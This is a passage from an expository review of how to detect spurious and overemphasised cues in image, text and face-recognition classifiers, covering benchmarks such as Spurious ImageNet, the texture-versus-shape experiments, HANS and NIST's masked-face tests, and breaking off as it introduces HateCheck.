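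Ordinary testing can't reveal that a model mistakes a feeder alone for a hummingbird if every feeder in the test set appears with a hummingbird. Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it can make a model give the label even when the object is absent. To find such features, they broke down each class's score in an adversarially trained network into components and had a person inspect the ten most promising. The inspection took about 45 seconds per class. A second person then checked the results, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

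Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 features. The test measures how often a model gives a genuine picture of the class a higher score for that class than a picture with only the feature. A perfect model gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. A ConvNeXt-L network trained on ImageNet alone got 0.80, and the same design first trained on a much larger set of labelled pictures got 0.91. These results are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often the mistake occurs in ordinary use, because the test set includes only photographs that had already misled at least two of four networks.

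The formal definition would also count a buckle as a harmful spurious feature if it made a network label a belt "purse". It requires only that a cue often appear with the class without guaranteeing it, as a buckle does with purses. Human inspectors kept out cases like this because they marked a component only when it mainly showed something that wasn't part of the class object.

Neuhaus and colleagues propose a repair called SpuFix, which stops a spurious component from adding to a class's score. In the adversarially trained network, this raised the score on Spurious ImageNet from 0.63 to 0.76 and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Like other methods that suppress a cue, SpuFix is suitable for a spurious cue such as the feeder, but not for a relevant one such as the buckle.

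*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of test on language models that can answer questions about pictures. It compares pictures of an object with and without a cue, and does the same for pictures that lack the object. Llama 3.2, from 2024, recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures. For GPT-4o-mini, also from 2024, recognition on one collection of everyday photographs fell from 88.0% to 67.6% when the most influential cue for each object was missing.

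The same four groups of pictures would also work for testing whether a model relies too much on a buckle or a handle. However, SpurLens discards any proposed cue that is part of the object, such as a laptop's screen, so its results can't show whether models rely too much on such parts.

### Ranking pictures by a cue

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) order all the pictures in a class by how strongly they show a cue, instead of looking for pictures that lack it completely. They first extended the crowd-worker study behind *Salient ImageNet* to all 1,000 classes, with five features for each. The workers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs, across 357 classes, to be spurious.

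Each feature is judged relevant or spurious for a particular class, because the same feature can be relevant to one class and spurious for another. A feature that responds to flowers is relevant to daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies. Of the features that were spurious for some class, 64% were relevant to a different one.

Moayeri and colleagues tested 89 models, and all of them did worse when the spurious cues were weak, by 10 to 30 percentage points on average. They ranked each class's validation pictures by "spuriosity", which is the average strength of the class's spurious features after adjusting each for its usual level and spread in that class. The "spurious gap" is the accuracy on the ten highest-ranked pictures minus the accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked.

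The gaps varied about three times as much between classes as between models, and models tended to have large gaps for the same classes (average correlation 0.69). Moayeri and colleagues conclude that the training data matter more than the model's design. The feeder result, where four networks made the same mistake, fits that conclusion, but models can still differ, as the ResNet-50s did in their weak points for purses.

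In 16% of the classes, the models were more accurate without the cue. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54 points lower when the rest of the car was prominent. The car is a spurious cue for the wheel but a relevant one for several classes of car, and the models often chose one of those classes instead. These pictures contain both objects, so the errors are partly a fault in ImageNet's labels.

Moayeri and colleagues calculated gaps only for the spurious pairs. Overemphasised features would be among the 4,370 pairs that the workers judged relevant, and an engineer could rank purses by the buckle feature in the same way. Moayeri and colleagues retrained the final layer of several networks on low-ranked pictures until the gap fell below 5%, which lowered accuracy by one to three points. That threshold suits a spurious cue, for which the ideal gap is close to zero, but it could be too low for a relevant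 cue, for which some gap is justified.

### Newer tools and the two faults

Several tools from 2025 and 2026 sort cues automatically, but they don't always separate relevant cues from spurious ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 failures of models that process images and text, and calls them all spurious correlations. In one, a model labels a person as skiing when they are only walking with ski poles. The paper's categories also include mistakes based on an object's texture or material, which are often relevant cues.

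*UNMASK* (2026), a tool for text classifiers, separates correlations in the training data from those that a model uses. This distinction is helpful, but it doesn't separate relevant cues from spurious ones. *UNMASK* counts any attribute that changes the probability of a label as a spurious correlation, so "amazing" in a film review would qualify, as it does under the strict rule for single words.

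*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) presents a tool that finds visual concepts in a dataset and, for each class, sorts them into target concepts, such as a sea turtle's shell, and context concepts, such as the beach. The tool counts a context concept as a bias if it is unusually common in the class. For instance, about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtle pictures show a beach, and only 15% were taken underwater.

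*ConceptScope* sorts the concepts by masking parts of the picture and measuring how well CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, still matches the picture with the class name. The necessity score is the match for the unmasked picture divided by the match with the concept covered. The sufficiency score is the match with only the concept visible divided by the match for the unmasked picture. *ConceptScope* classifies concepts with a high average of the two scores as targets.

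*ConceptScope* classes concepts as relevant according to how much one model, CLIP, relies on them. The beach could therefore become a target concept if CLIP depended heavily on it, and a turtle's flippers could be classed as context if CLIP neglected them. Only context concepts can count as biases, so *ConceptScope* would never report excessive reliance on a target concept such as the turtle's shell.

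*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) comes closer to treating both faults. Its tool, Detect, generates images, changes one feature at a time and measures the effect on the classifier's output. A feature is relevant if changing it can change the correct label. If an irrelevant feature has a large effect on the output, Detect reports a spurious dependence. When a relevant feature changes, the output should change too, so Detect checks whether the new answer is right.

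In one example, the tool Detect changes the glasses in a picture of a face, and a classifier meant to recognise glasses answers "no glasses" although they are still there. Detect classifies this as a failure to generalise, not as a spurious dependence, so engineers can use it to catch mistakes involving relevant cues without being told to suppress those cues. But Detect's formal definition depends on whether the correct label changes, so an optional part such as a buckle would count as irrelevant and a classifier's use of it as spurious.

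A method from July 2026 avoids inspecting the cues at all. It is meant for data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026) describe it in *From Training to Deployment*. They assume that spurious cues vary from one environment to another while relevant cues stay equally common. An engineer picks one environment as the reference and replaces a cue's values in each of the others with values from the reference. The average change in the model's output is its sensitivity to the cue in that environment. The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio (NSR) is then:

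NSR = variance of the sensitivities ÷ (mean of the sensitivities)²

If the assumption holds, sensitivity to a relevant cue is the same in every environment, so its variance and NSR are zero. Sensitivity to a spurious cue varies, so its NSR is positive. Vlontzos and colleagues prove this for linear models, which add up weighted cues, if there are at least three environments and they aren't all the same distance from the reference.

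The weight that the model gives a cue cancels out of the NSR formula. The method can therefore find spurious cues even when their weights are small, but it can't detect overemphasis. Suppose several shops sell purses with buckles equally often. Doubling the buckle's points in the toy classifier's score doubles the sensitivity in every shop, so the NSR stays at zero. If some shops sell mostly purses with zips, the NSR will usually be positive, and the method will classify the buckle as spurious whether its weight is sensible or excessive.

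The method separated the two kinds of cue perfectly in simulations that met its assumptions, but it did much worse on real data. Prior domain knowledge identified 8 of the 12 features in a set of bicycle-hire records as causes of demand. When the best versions of the method ranked the features by how likely they were to be causal, an average of 75% of the top seven were among those eight, compared with 67% by chance. On wine-quality data, the best figure was 57%, compared with 55% by chance. The bicycle data also violate the method's main assumption, because temperature is one of the eight causes but its average differs by 6 to 9 °C between environments.

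## What changing the test input shows

Barlow compares different purses, so something other than the buckle may explain the extra mistakes. An experimenter can avoid this problem by editing only the buckle in a single picture. If the classifier's answer then changes, the edit caused the change. But an edit can alter more than the experimenter intended, and most disputes about these experiments concern what else changed.

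### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known experiment of this kind puts two conflicting cues in the same picture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer to make 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Style transfer repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. People and four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard type of image classifier, sorted the pictures into 16 everyday categories.

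The score counts only answers that match either the shape or the texture. Of these, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose the shape 22.1% of the time and the texture 77.9%. The other three networks also favoured texture, choosing it between 57% and 83% of the time.

Geirhos and colleagues had first tried silhouettes and line drawings, which remove texture. The networks did much worse than people, but they might have failed only because these images look nothing like the photographs in the training set. The conflict pictures look more like ordinary photographs.

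An elephant's skin is a relevant cue, so if networks neglect shape in favour of texture, they overemphasise a relevant cue for many classes at once. The experiment can't establish this, because a cat with an elephant's skin has no correct label, so the answer "elephant" can't be counted as a mistake. The instructions told participants that there was "no right or wrong answer".

### Objections to the conflict pictures

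Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to this design.

The textures also contain colour and pieces of shape. The "bottle texture", for instance, comes from a picture of many bottles side by side, so a network that answers "bottle" may be recognising bottles by their outlines.

Another objection is that the texture covers the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only its own outline. A CNN adds up evidence from all over the picture, so the texture has an unfair advantage. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) supports this objection. It turned the backgrounds white and then gradually faded the texture back in, and ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion.

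The last objection is that the people answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's outline, which may have encouraged them to look for shapes.

Another problem is that the usual score leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that identifies the shape in 8% of the pictures and the texture in 2% therefore gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues let CNNs choose from all their usual labels, the top answer matched the shape in only 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of the answers matched neither.

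Kim and colleagues built a new test set with separate pictures for shape and texture. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on these pictures, or almost exactly even, compared with 0.77 on the conflict pictures. The choice of categories may have contributed to this result. Kim and colleagues picked half the categories because people recognise them by shape, and half because people recognise them by texture.

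The result also depends on the conflict pictures. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports a weaker preference for shape on newly made pictures than on ones adapted from the original experiment. In a later test with conflict pictures, in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard networks again mostly followed texture, while networks trained with help from language shifted towards shape.

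### Preferring a cue and relying on it

Even a perfect conflict picture would only measure which cue a model prefers, and a model can prefer a cue without relying on it. Suppose a toy classifier gives three points to the animal whose skin it detects and two to the animal whose shape it detects, then picks the animal with more points. It labels every cat with an elephant's skin "elephant", so it always prefers texture. But if someone smooths away the skin in an ordinary picture of an elephant, the elephant still gets two points for its shape and no other animal gets any. The classifier labels every such picture correctly, so it doesn't rely on texture.

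Burgert and colleagues note that, conversely, a model can depend heavily on a cue in ordinary pictures even though it follows a more conspicuous cue when the two conflict.

An overemphasised feature is one that the model fails without, so reliance is what matters for finding one. Burgert and colleagues measured it with suppression tests, in which they removed one kind of cue and recorded how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and altered them in four ways:

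- To remove global shape, they cut the picture into nine tiles and shuffled them.
- To remove local shape, they shuffled 36 smaller tiles, which also breaks up parts such as heads and wheels.
- To remove texture, they smoothed fine surface detail with a filter that preserves strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people each saw one version of each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose a name from an alphabetical list without icons. They could also answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

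| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Cutting an image into 36 tiles and shuffling them leaves its texture and colour mostly intact. A network that recognised objects mainly by texture should have kept most of its accuracy, but the ordinary ResNet-50 kept only 28%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks like this ResNet-50 rely mainly on local shape.

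People also lost the most accuracy when local shape was missing, so some loss is reasonable. The ResNet-50 with modern training is a good reference for judging whether the ordinary ResNet-50 loses too much. It has the same design and nearly the same accuracy on the original pictures (93%, compared with 95%), yet it keeps 62% without local shape, so much of the ordinary network's loss was avoidable. Modern training doesn't always prevent such a loss, since EfficientNet keeps only 24%.

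Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that a network can learn more cues without losing accuracy. They compared 32 ResNet-50 models trained in different ways, and the more accurate models tended to use both shape and texture more.

There are reasons to treat the 28% with caution. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if its probability was above 0.5. When they accepted the most probable answer whatever its probability, the ordinary ResNet-50's figure rose to 36%, and ConvNeXtV2's rose from 65% to 75%, almost the same as for people. Modern training also often includes pictures with pieces cut out or mixed together, so networks trained this way may be more used to damaged pictures.

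Local shape also includes many cues. Shuffling the tiles disrupts heads, wheels, handles and buckles together, so the test can't show that a network depends on any one of them.

The pattern also depends on the task. In a separate test on all of ImageNet, removing local shape hurt performance more than removing texture for 88% of classes. The exceptions included corn, zebras and guacamole, which people also recognise largely by their surface. Networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture, which suits classes such as farmland, and many networks trained on medical images relied heavily on colour.

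### Equal damage

A year later, *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) challenged the comparison between shape and texture. One alteration can reduce accuracy more than another either because the network relied more on what was removed or because the alteration destroyed more useful information. If shuffling tiles destroys more useful information than smoothing does, a larger drop in accuracy from shuffling doesn't show that the network relies more on shape.

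Jiang and colleagues therefore estimated the damage without using the networks. They took simple measurements of each picture and calculated how well these separated the 16 categories:

J = spread between categories ÷ spread within categories

SDI = 1 − J(altered pictures) ÷ J(original pictures)

The Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is zero if the categories are as easy to separate after an alteration as before it, and it rises as they become harder to separate. Jiang and colleagues reversed the earlier conclusion when they compared alterations with similar SDI values. All five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from warping, which distorts shape.

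The matching can't be the whole explanation, because Jiang and colleagues also altered the images differently. They warped pictures instead of shuffling tiles, and they used an ordinary blur instead of the edge-preserving filter. At the standard settings, before any matching, four of the five networks lost more accuracy from the blur than from the warping. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after warping. Burgert and colleagues also found that this blur damages shape more than the edge-preserving filter does, so some of the loss may come from missing shape.

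Whether CNNs rely more on texture or on shape therefore remains unsettled, and the answer may depend on how the experimenter removes each one. The comparison between the two ResNet-50s avoids this problem because both networks received the same shuffled pictures, so the gap between 28% and 62% must come from differences between the networks.

### When the edit itself misleads

The simplest way to test whether a network relies on a buckle is to cover the buckle with a black square. But black squares are rare in training pictures, so the network may respond to the square itself. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) calls this missingness bias.

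Jain and colleagues blacked out small patches of ImageNet pictures and recorded ResNet-50's predictions. As they removed more patches, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the picture covered, most predictions had little to do with the object. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least important patches first.

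If a classifier answers "crossword puzzle" when someone covers the buckle in a picture, the cover itself may have caused the error, and the classifier may not have been relying on the buckle at all. Covering an equally large area of plain leather in the same picture is a useful check. Only the extra loss in performance from covering the buckle is evidence that the classifier relies on it. Shuffling an image's tiles raises the same doubt because it creates unfamiliar edges all over the picture.

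Jain and colleagues found two ways to reduce the problem. One was to retrain the network on pictures with half of their patches blacked out. The other was to use a vision transformer, a type of network that processes a picture as a set of patches. The set can be incomplete, so the experimenter can leave a patch out instead of painting over it.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show how serious the problem can be. A network correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but it answered "healthy" when they blacked out other parts of the scan, although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer on masked and on full inputs:

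Missingness bias = D( answer frequencies on masked inputs ‖ answer frequencies on full inputs )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero if the model gives each answer with the same frequency in both cases.

Their remedy leaves the model unchanged and adds a small correction to its outputs, fitted so that the answer on a masked input matches the model's own answer on the full input. The correction takes little compute and also works for text and tables, but it could hide an overemphasised feature. If a mask covers the buckle and the model stops answering "purse", the correction pushes the answer back towards "purse", whether the black patch or the missing buckle caused the change.

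In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) divide a picture into 196 patches, remove one at a time and record how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. They then divide the average fall for patches outside a box drawn around the object by the average fall for patches inside it. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model relies on a spurious cue.

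A purse's buckle is inside the box, so a classifier that used only the buckle would get an excellent score. The 196 separate values would be more informative, because the largest falls would all be at the buckle. A small fall elsewhere is harder to interpret. Removing the handle may have no effect because the model ignores handles, or because it can still recognise the purse from the flap.

### Watermarks on heatmaps

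Instead of testing edits one by one, many engineers look at an attribution map, a heatmap that scores each pixel's importance to the model's answer. High scores on the buckle's pixels don't necessarily mean that the model relies on the buckle.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this inference with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the collection. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the label. In another, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats, so it did not help. The third had no watermarks.

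The networks trained on the predictive watermark used it. Clark and colleagues measured the chance that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat, where guessing scores 0.5. These networks scored 0.92 on pictures like their training set but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained with the uninformative watermark scored about 0.89 on both.

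The heatmaps barely reflected this difference. All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whether or not the watermark had been predictive in training. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, while whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained at most 3%. The watermarked area received the most importance in networks trained without any watermarks.

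Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly highlight whatever stands out in the picture. For some methods, reversing the number code for light and dark pixels made the watermark seem less important than the same area without it. Buckles are often shiny and sharp-edged, so a map that highlights a buckle is weak evidence that the model relies on it. The drop from 0.92 to 0.79, by contrast, is direct evidence that the model relies on the watermark.

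### Sentences with the cue held fixed

Text allows cleaner edits, but removing a cue such as "not" can change the correct label. Researchers therefore often keep the cue and change other words until a different label is correct, then check whether the model predicts the new label or the one associated with the cue.

HANS, a test set for natural language inference, checks whether models rely too much on word overlap. Every word in the second sentence also appears in the first, but in half of the tests the second sentence doesn't follow. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor". A model that treats overlap as sufficient will wrongly answer that the second sentence follows.

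Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with a second test set from MNLI, the dataset they had trained their models on. In each pair in this test set, more than 80% of the words in the second sentence also appear in the first. The table gives accuracy on the pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

| Model | HANS | High-overlap pairs from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (2018) | 12.9% | 82.5% |
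| RoBERTa-large (2019) | 56.2% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa appears to depend heavily on overlap when tested on HANS, but hardly at all when tested on the MNLI pairs. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to other changes in the HANS sentences. To create pairs where the second sentence completely overlaps with the first but doesn't follow from it, HANS uses constructions such as the passive voice or "Probably the artists saw the authors". These are rare in MNLI, so a model may fail on HANS because it hasn't learned them.

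That explanation fits RoBERTa better than BERT. A model that was merely confused by the passive voice might guess, and RoBERTa's 56.2% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. BERT, however, wrongly answered 87% of the time that the second sentence follows from the first. It seems to fall back on overlap when it can't interpret the sentence, so HANS probably reveals both a missing skill and too much reliance on overlap.

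### Checking a cue by rewriting it away

*UNMASK*, the tool from August 2026 that separates correlations in the data from those that a model uses, instead removes the cue and rewrites the sentence so that the label stays the same. For example, "The differential will not grow" could become "The differential will stay the same", which has no "not" but still contradicts the claim that the differential compounds to a hefty sum.

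The process has four steps:

1. A language model proposes patterns in the training examples and writes each as a short program, such as one that checks whether the second sentence contains a negation word.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go along with a label in two separate parts of the data. For MNLI, this and the removal of duplicates and faulty programs reduced 625 proposals to ten.
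3. A screening step uses examples that contain the cue but have a different label from the one it usually accompanies. A cue passes if the classifier gives the usual label more often on these examples than on examples without the cue.
4. One language model rewrites examples to remove the cue, and another checks that the correct label is unchanged. If the classifier's probability for the usual label falls reliably, the tool counts the cue as one that the classifier uses.

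All ten cues passed the screening, and the rewriting confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for a smaller version of RoBERTa. Removing overlap of more than two words lowered the probability of "follows" by 15 percentage points on average, and removing negation words lowered the probability of "contradicts" by 8 points. The cue with the strongest link to its label in the data, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, was not confirmed for either model, so a strong correlation in the data doesn't mean that a model uses the cue.

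*UNMASK* treats overlap and negation as spurious, but Joshi and colleagues estimate that both are largely necessary, so they are better candidates for overemphasised features than for spurious ones. The test suits this question because it leaves the model with other evidence for the same label. But it sets no threshold for excessive reliance. A fall of 8 points may not change any answers, and even a good model might be slightly less confident after losing a useful word.

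The edits are also imperfect. When researchers checked 100 of them, 94 had kept the correct label. Rewriting one cue can change the rest of the sentence too, and the tool often removes several cues together, so the measured fall may exaggerate each cue's effect.

On film reviews, the tool confirmed none of the 13 sets of words that it could test, such as "superb" and "excellent". *UNMASK* presents this as a correct result, because such words are what the task is about. The result could also mean that the classifier uses a healthy range of cues. The rewritten review still has to be positive, so it contains other positive words that the classifier can use. A classifier that overemphasised "superb" would have become less confident.

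### Four tests for a suspected cue

The table compares four tests for an example plate classifier that relies on a spurious cue (food) and an example purse classifier that overemphasises the buckle. For words such as "not", the first test has to use rewriting like that in *UNMASK*, so that the correct label stays the same.

| Test | Ideal model | Model that relies on a spurious cue | Model that overemphasises a relevant cue |
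|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue and keep the object (an empty plate; a purse without a buckle) | Usually right, but somewhat less often if the cue is relevant | Right only if it has also learned the relevant cues | Usually wrong |
| Show the cue without the object (food on a table; a buckle on a belt) | Doesn't give the label | Often gives the label | Often gives the label |
| Leave only the other relevant cues (a bare plate on a blank background; a purse's handle and flap) | Usually right | Right only if it has also learned the relevant cues | Usually wrong |
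| Set the cue against them (food on a frisbee; a purse's buckle on a suitcase) | Follows the other cues if they are strong enough | Often follows the cue | Often follows the cue |

Testing a model on the cue alone, or on inputs where the cue conflicts with other cues, doesn't reveal whether an overweighted cue is part of the object. The model gives the same wrong answers in either case.

Removing the cue and leaving only the other relevant cues can distinguish an overemphasised cue from a spurious one, but only if the plate classifier has also learned what plates look like. Many models with a spurious cue have probably learned the relevant ones too. About 70% of ImageNet's hummingbird pictures show no feeder, so a network has many examples from which to learn the bird itself. By definition, a model with an overemphasised cue relies too little on the other relevant cues, so it fails both tests.

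If the plate classifier has learned nothing except food, it also fails both tests. A picture of the whole object on a blank background distinguishes it from the purse classifier. The purse classifier gets this picture right because the buckle is still there, while the plate classifier gets it wrong because the food is gone. The sign of an overemphasised cue is therefore that a model recognises the whole object by itself but fails much more often than an equally accurate model when only the other relevant cues remain.

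## What systems in use show

When people began wearing masks in 2020, the change worked much like a suppression test for face-recognition systems, because a mask hides the nose and mouth while the person stays the same. With content filters and chatbots, the opposite often happens: the cue is present without its usual meaning, since people also use slurs and alarming words harmlessly. Nobody designed these situations as experiments, and outsiders seldom know how the developers trained the systems.

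### Faces behind masks

A face-verification algorithm decides whether two photographs show the same person. It turns each photograph into a template, a list of numbers, and accepts the pair if the templates are similar enough. Its false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs it rejects, and its false match rate is the share of different-person pairs it accepts.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 89 face recognition algorithms from before the pandemic on masked faces. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) compared portraits from immigration applications with border-crossing photographs to which they had added digital masks. They set each algorithm's threshold to allow one false match in 100,000 on unmasked photographs and used the same threshold for the masked ones.

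The most accurate algorithms rejected about 0.3% of pairs of photos of the same person without masks and about 5% with the largest mask, which hid around 70% of the face. Others that rejected fewer than 1% without masks rejected 20% to 50% with them. Larger masks caused more errors. The median algorithm's error rate rose about tenfold when the mask left the nose uncovered, 25-fold when it covered the nose in the usual way, and 36-fold when it reached nearly to the eyes.

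Some of this loss was unavoidable, because hiding the nose and mouth removes information that helps tell people apart. Only the loss that another algorithm avoids on the same photographs can be attributed to excessive reliance on the lower face.

*Analysis of face detection, face landmarking, and face recognition performance* (2022) reports a small experiment in which one network's accuracy fell from 96.6% on unmasked faces to 86.7% on masked ones, and infers that the covered areas hold significant information. That may well be true, but the same network reached 95.2% on masked faces after further training on them, so most of the original loss was avoidable.

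### How much of the loss later algorithms avoided

NIST's second report, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (2020), added 65 algorithms that developers had submitted since mid-March 2020. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka found that a common type of mask multiplied the median new algorithm's error rate by 20.6, compared with 27.7 for the older algorithms. This improvement was modest, but results differed greatly between developers.

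The table gives results for that mask, a wide, light blue one that covers the nose. The last column shows the share of masked photographs for which the algorithm produced no template, often because it found no face. Ngan and colleagues count these as failed matches, so the masked error rate includes them.

| Algorithm | Submitted | Error without mask | Error with mask | No template with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
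| Deepglint | November 2019 | 0.39% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Dahua, older | December 2019 | 0.38% | 17.8% | 12.6% |
| Dahua, newer | August 2020 | 0.34% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| Idemia, older | October 2019 | 1.11% | 64.7% | 0.7% |
| Idemia, newer | July 2020 | 0.48% | 5.4% | 0.7% |
| Canon, older | December 2019 | 2.49% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Canon, newer | August 2020 | 0.36% | 7.3% | 0.0% |

Deepglint's algorithm and Dahua's older one were almost equally accurate without masks. With masks, Dahua's made more than seven times as many errors as Deepglint's on the same photographs. Deepglint's matched nearly 98% of the pairs from the visible part of the face alone, so most of Dahua's loss of accuracy was avoidable.

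However, most of the error arose because Dahua's older algorithm produced no template for 12.6% of the masked photographs. Only about five percentage points came from comparing faces. The newer version produced a template every time, which probably accounts for most of its improvement. The older version's face detector may have relied too much on noses and mouths, but that is a different fault from relying on them too much to tell people apart.

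Idemia's two versions failed to produce a template at the same rate, so those failures can't explain why the error rate fell from 64.7% to 5.4%. The older version must have gone wrong either in comparing the faces or in locating the face precisely. Ngan and colleagues warn that an algorithm can produce a template without having located the face properly.

The newer algorithms may also have been better in general. Idemia's error rate without masks fell by a factor of 2.3 between the two versions. If its error rate with masks had fallen by the same factor, it would still have been 28%. Another developer, Tevian, cut its masked error rate from 50.4% to 5.5%, while its unmasked rate fell only from 0.61% to 0.38%. A proportional fall would have left its masked rate at 31%. General improvement might not reduce both rates equally, but the masked rates fell far enough below these projections to suggest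 a change specific to masks.

Canon's error rate, by contrast, fell by a factor of nearly seven on unmasked faces but only 2.3 on masked ones, so general improvement could explain all of its gains on masked faces. Before-and-after figures for masked faces alone would have made Canon's progress look like a smaller version of Idemia's.

Experiments with known training data confirm that both more data and added masks can improve recognition of masked faces. *WebFace260M* (2022) describes training one network design on increasing shares of a very large collection of faces. Without any added masks, the error rate on masked faces fell from 71% to 47% as the share grew. Drawing masks on copies of the training pictures improved the results by nearly 10% at every size.

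By contrast, *A 3D model-based approach for fitting masks to faces in the wild* (2021) reports that networks trained on masked copies did better on pairs with real masks, but the network trained without those copies was still the best on unmasked pairs.

The best available algorithm is also only a provisional benchmark for how much loss is unavoidable. In November 2020, Deepglint's algorithm from a year earlier still had the lowest error rate in NIST's test with this mask, so newer algorithms were catching up with accuracy that was already possible. By December 2023, the lowest error rate was 0.60% with masks and 0.13% without, according to Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a vendor's summary of NIST's results. The summary gives a stricter limit on false matches than NIST used in 2020, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but a stricter limit would normally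 raise these error rates. Some of the loss that looked unavoidable in 2020 was therefore avoidable too.

### What else a mask changes

A mask can mislead an algorithm by its appearance, just as black squares pushed ImageNet networks towards "crossword puzzle". NIST drew masks of the same shape in several colours. One algorithm from the developer Cyberlink rejected 13% of same-person pairs with a white mask, 14% with light blue, 16% with black and 43% with red. A red mask hides no more of the face than a white one, so missing information can't explain the difference. The algorithm failed to produce a template for 7% of the red masks and about 3% of the white ones, which explains only a little of the difference. Deepglint's error rate stayed between 2.3% and 2.5% for all four colours.

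Masks can also cause false matches. When both photographs showed masks, most algorithms wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often as when only one did. The two masks probably made the templates more alike, in which case the mask acts as a spurious cue. Idemia's newer algorithm was one of two that kept their false match rates roughly constant.

NIST's masks were digital, and *MFR 2021* (2021), a report on a masked face recognition competition, questions whether such masks represent real ones. In 2020, the US Department of Homeland Security tested real masks on 582 volunteers, using 60 combinations of camera and matching algorithm. Without masks, the median combination identified about 93% of the volunteers and the best about 100%, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS finds facial recognition tech in COVID-19 mask wearers up to 96%*. With masks, the median was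 about 77% and the best 96%, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks*. Real masks therefore also affected some systems much more than others.

These figures include camera failures as well as algorithm failures. Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* reports that three quarters of the errors in the department's 2021 test, which also focused on masks, occurred while the system was taking the photograph.

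Nobody outside the companies can say why the older algorithms failed. NIST tested each one without seeing how it worked inside, and didn't know which developers had designed theirs with masks in mind. Idemia may have added masked faces to its training data, or it may have built a separate comparison for the area around the eyes, an approach that Ngan and colleagues outline. If the older training data contained many covered faces, the algorithm failed to use evidence that it could have learned from, but if they contained hardly any, it had little chance to learn to manage without the lower face.

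### Slurs without hate

Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or race. Slurs are a relevant cue because these attacks often contain them, but a slur alone doesn't show that a text is hate speech. Members of a group may use a slur for themselves, and people who condemn hate speech often quote it. Some hate speech also contains no slurs or swear words.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) built *HateCheck* to test these cases separately. It has 3,728 short texts in 29 groups called functional tests. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful texts, such as threats, slurs and insults in polite language. The other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, including reclaimed slurs, friendly swearing and texts that quote hate speech to condemn it.

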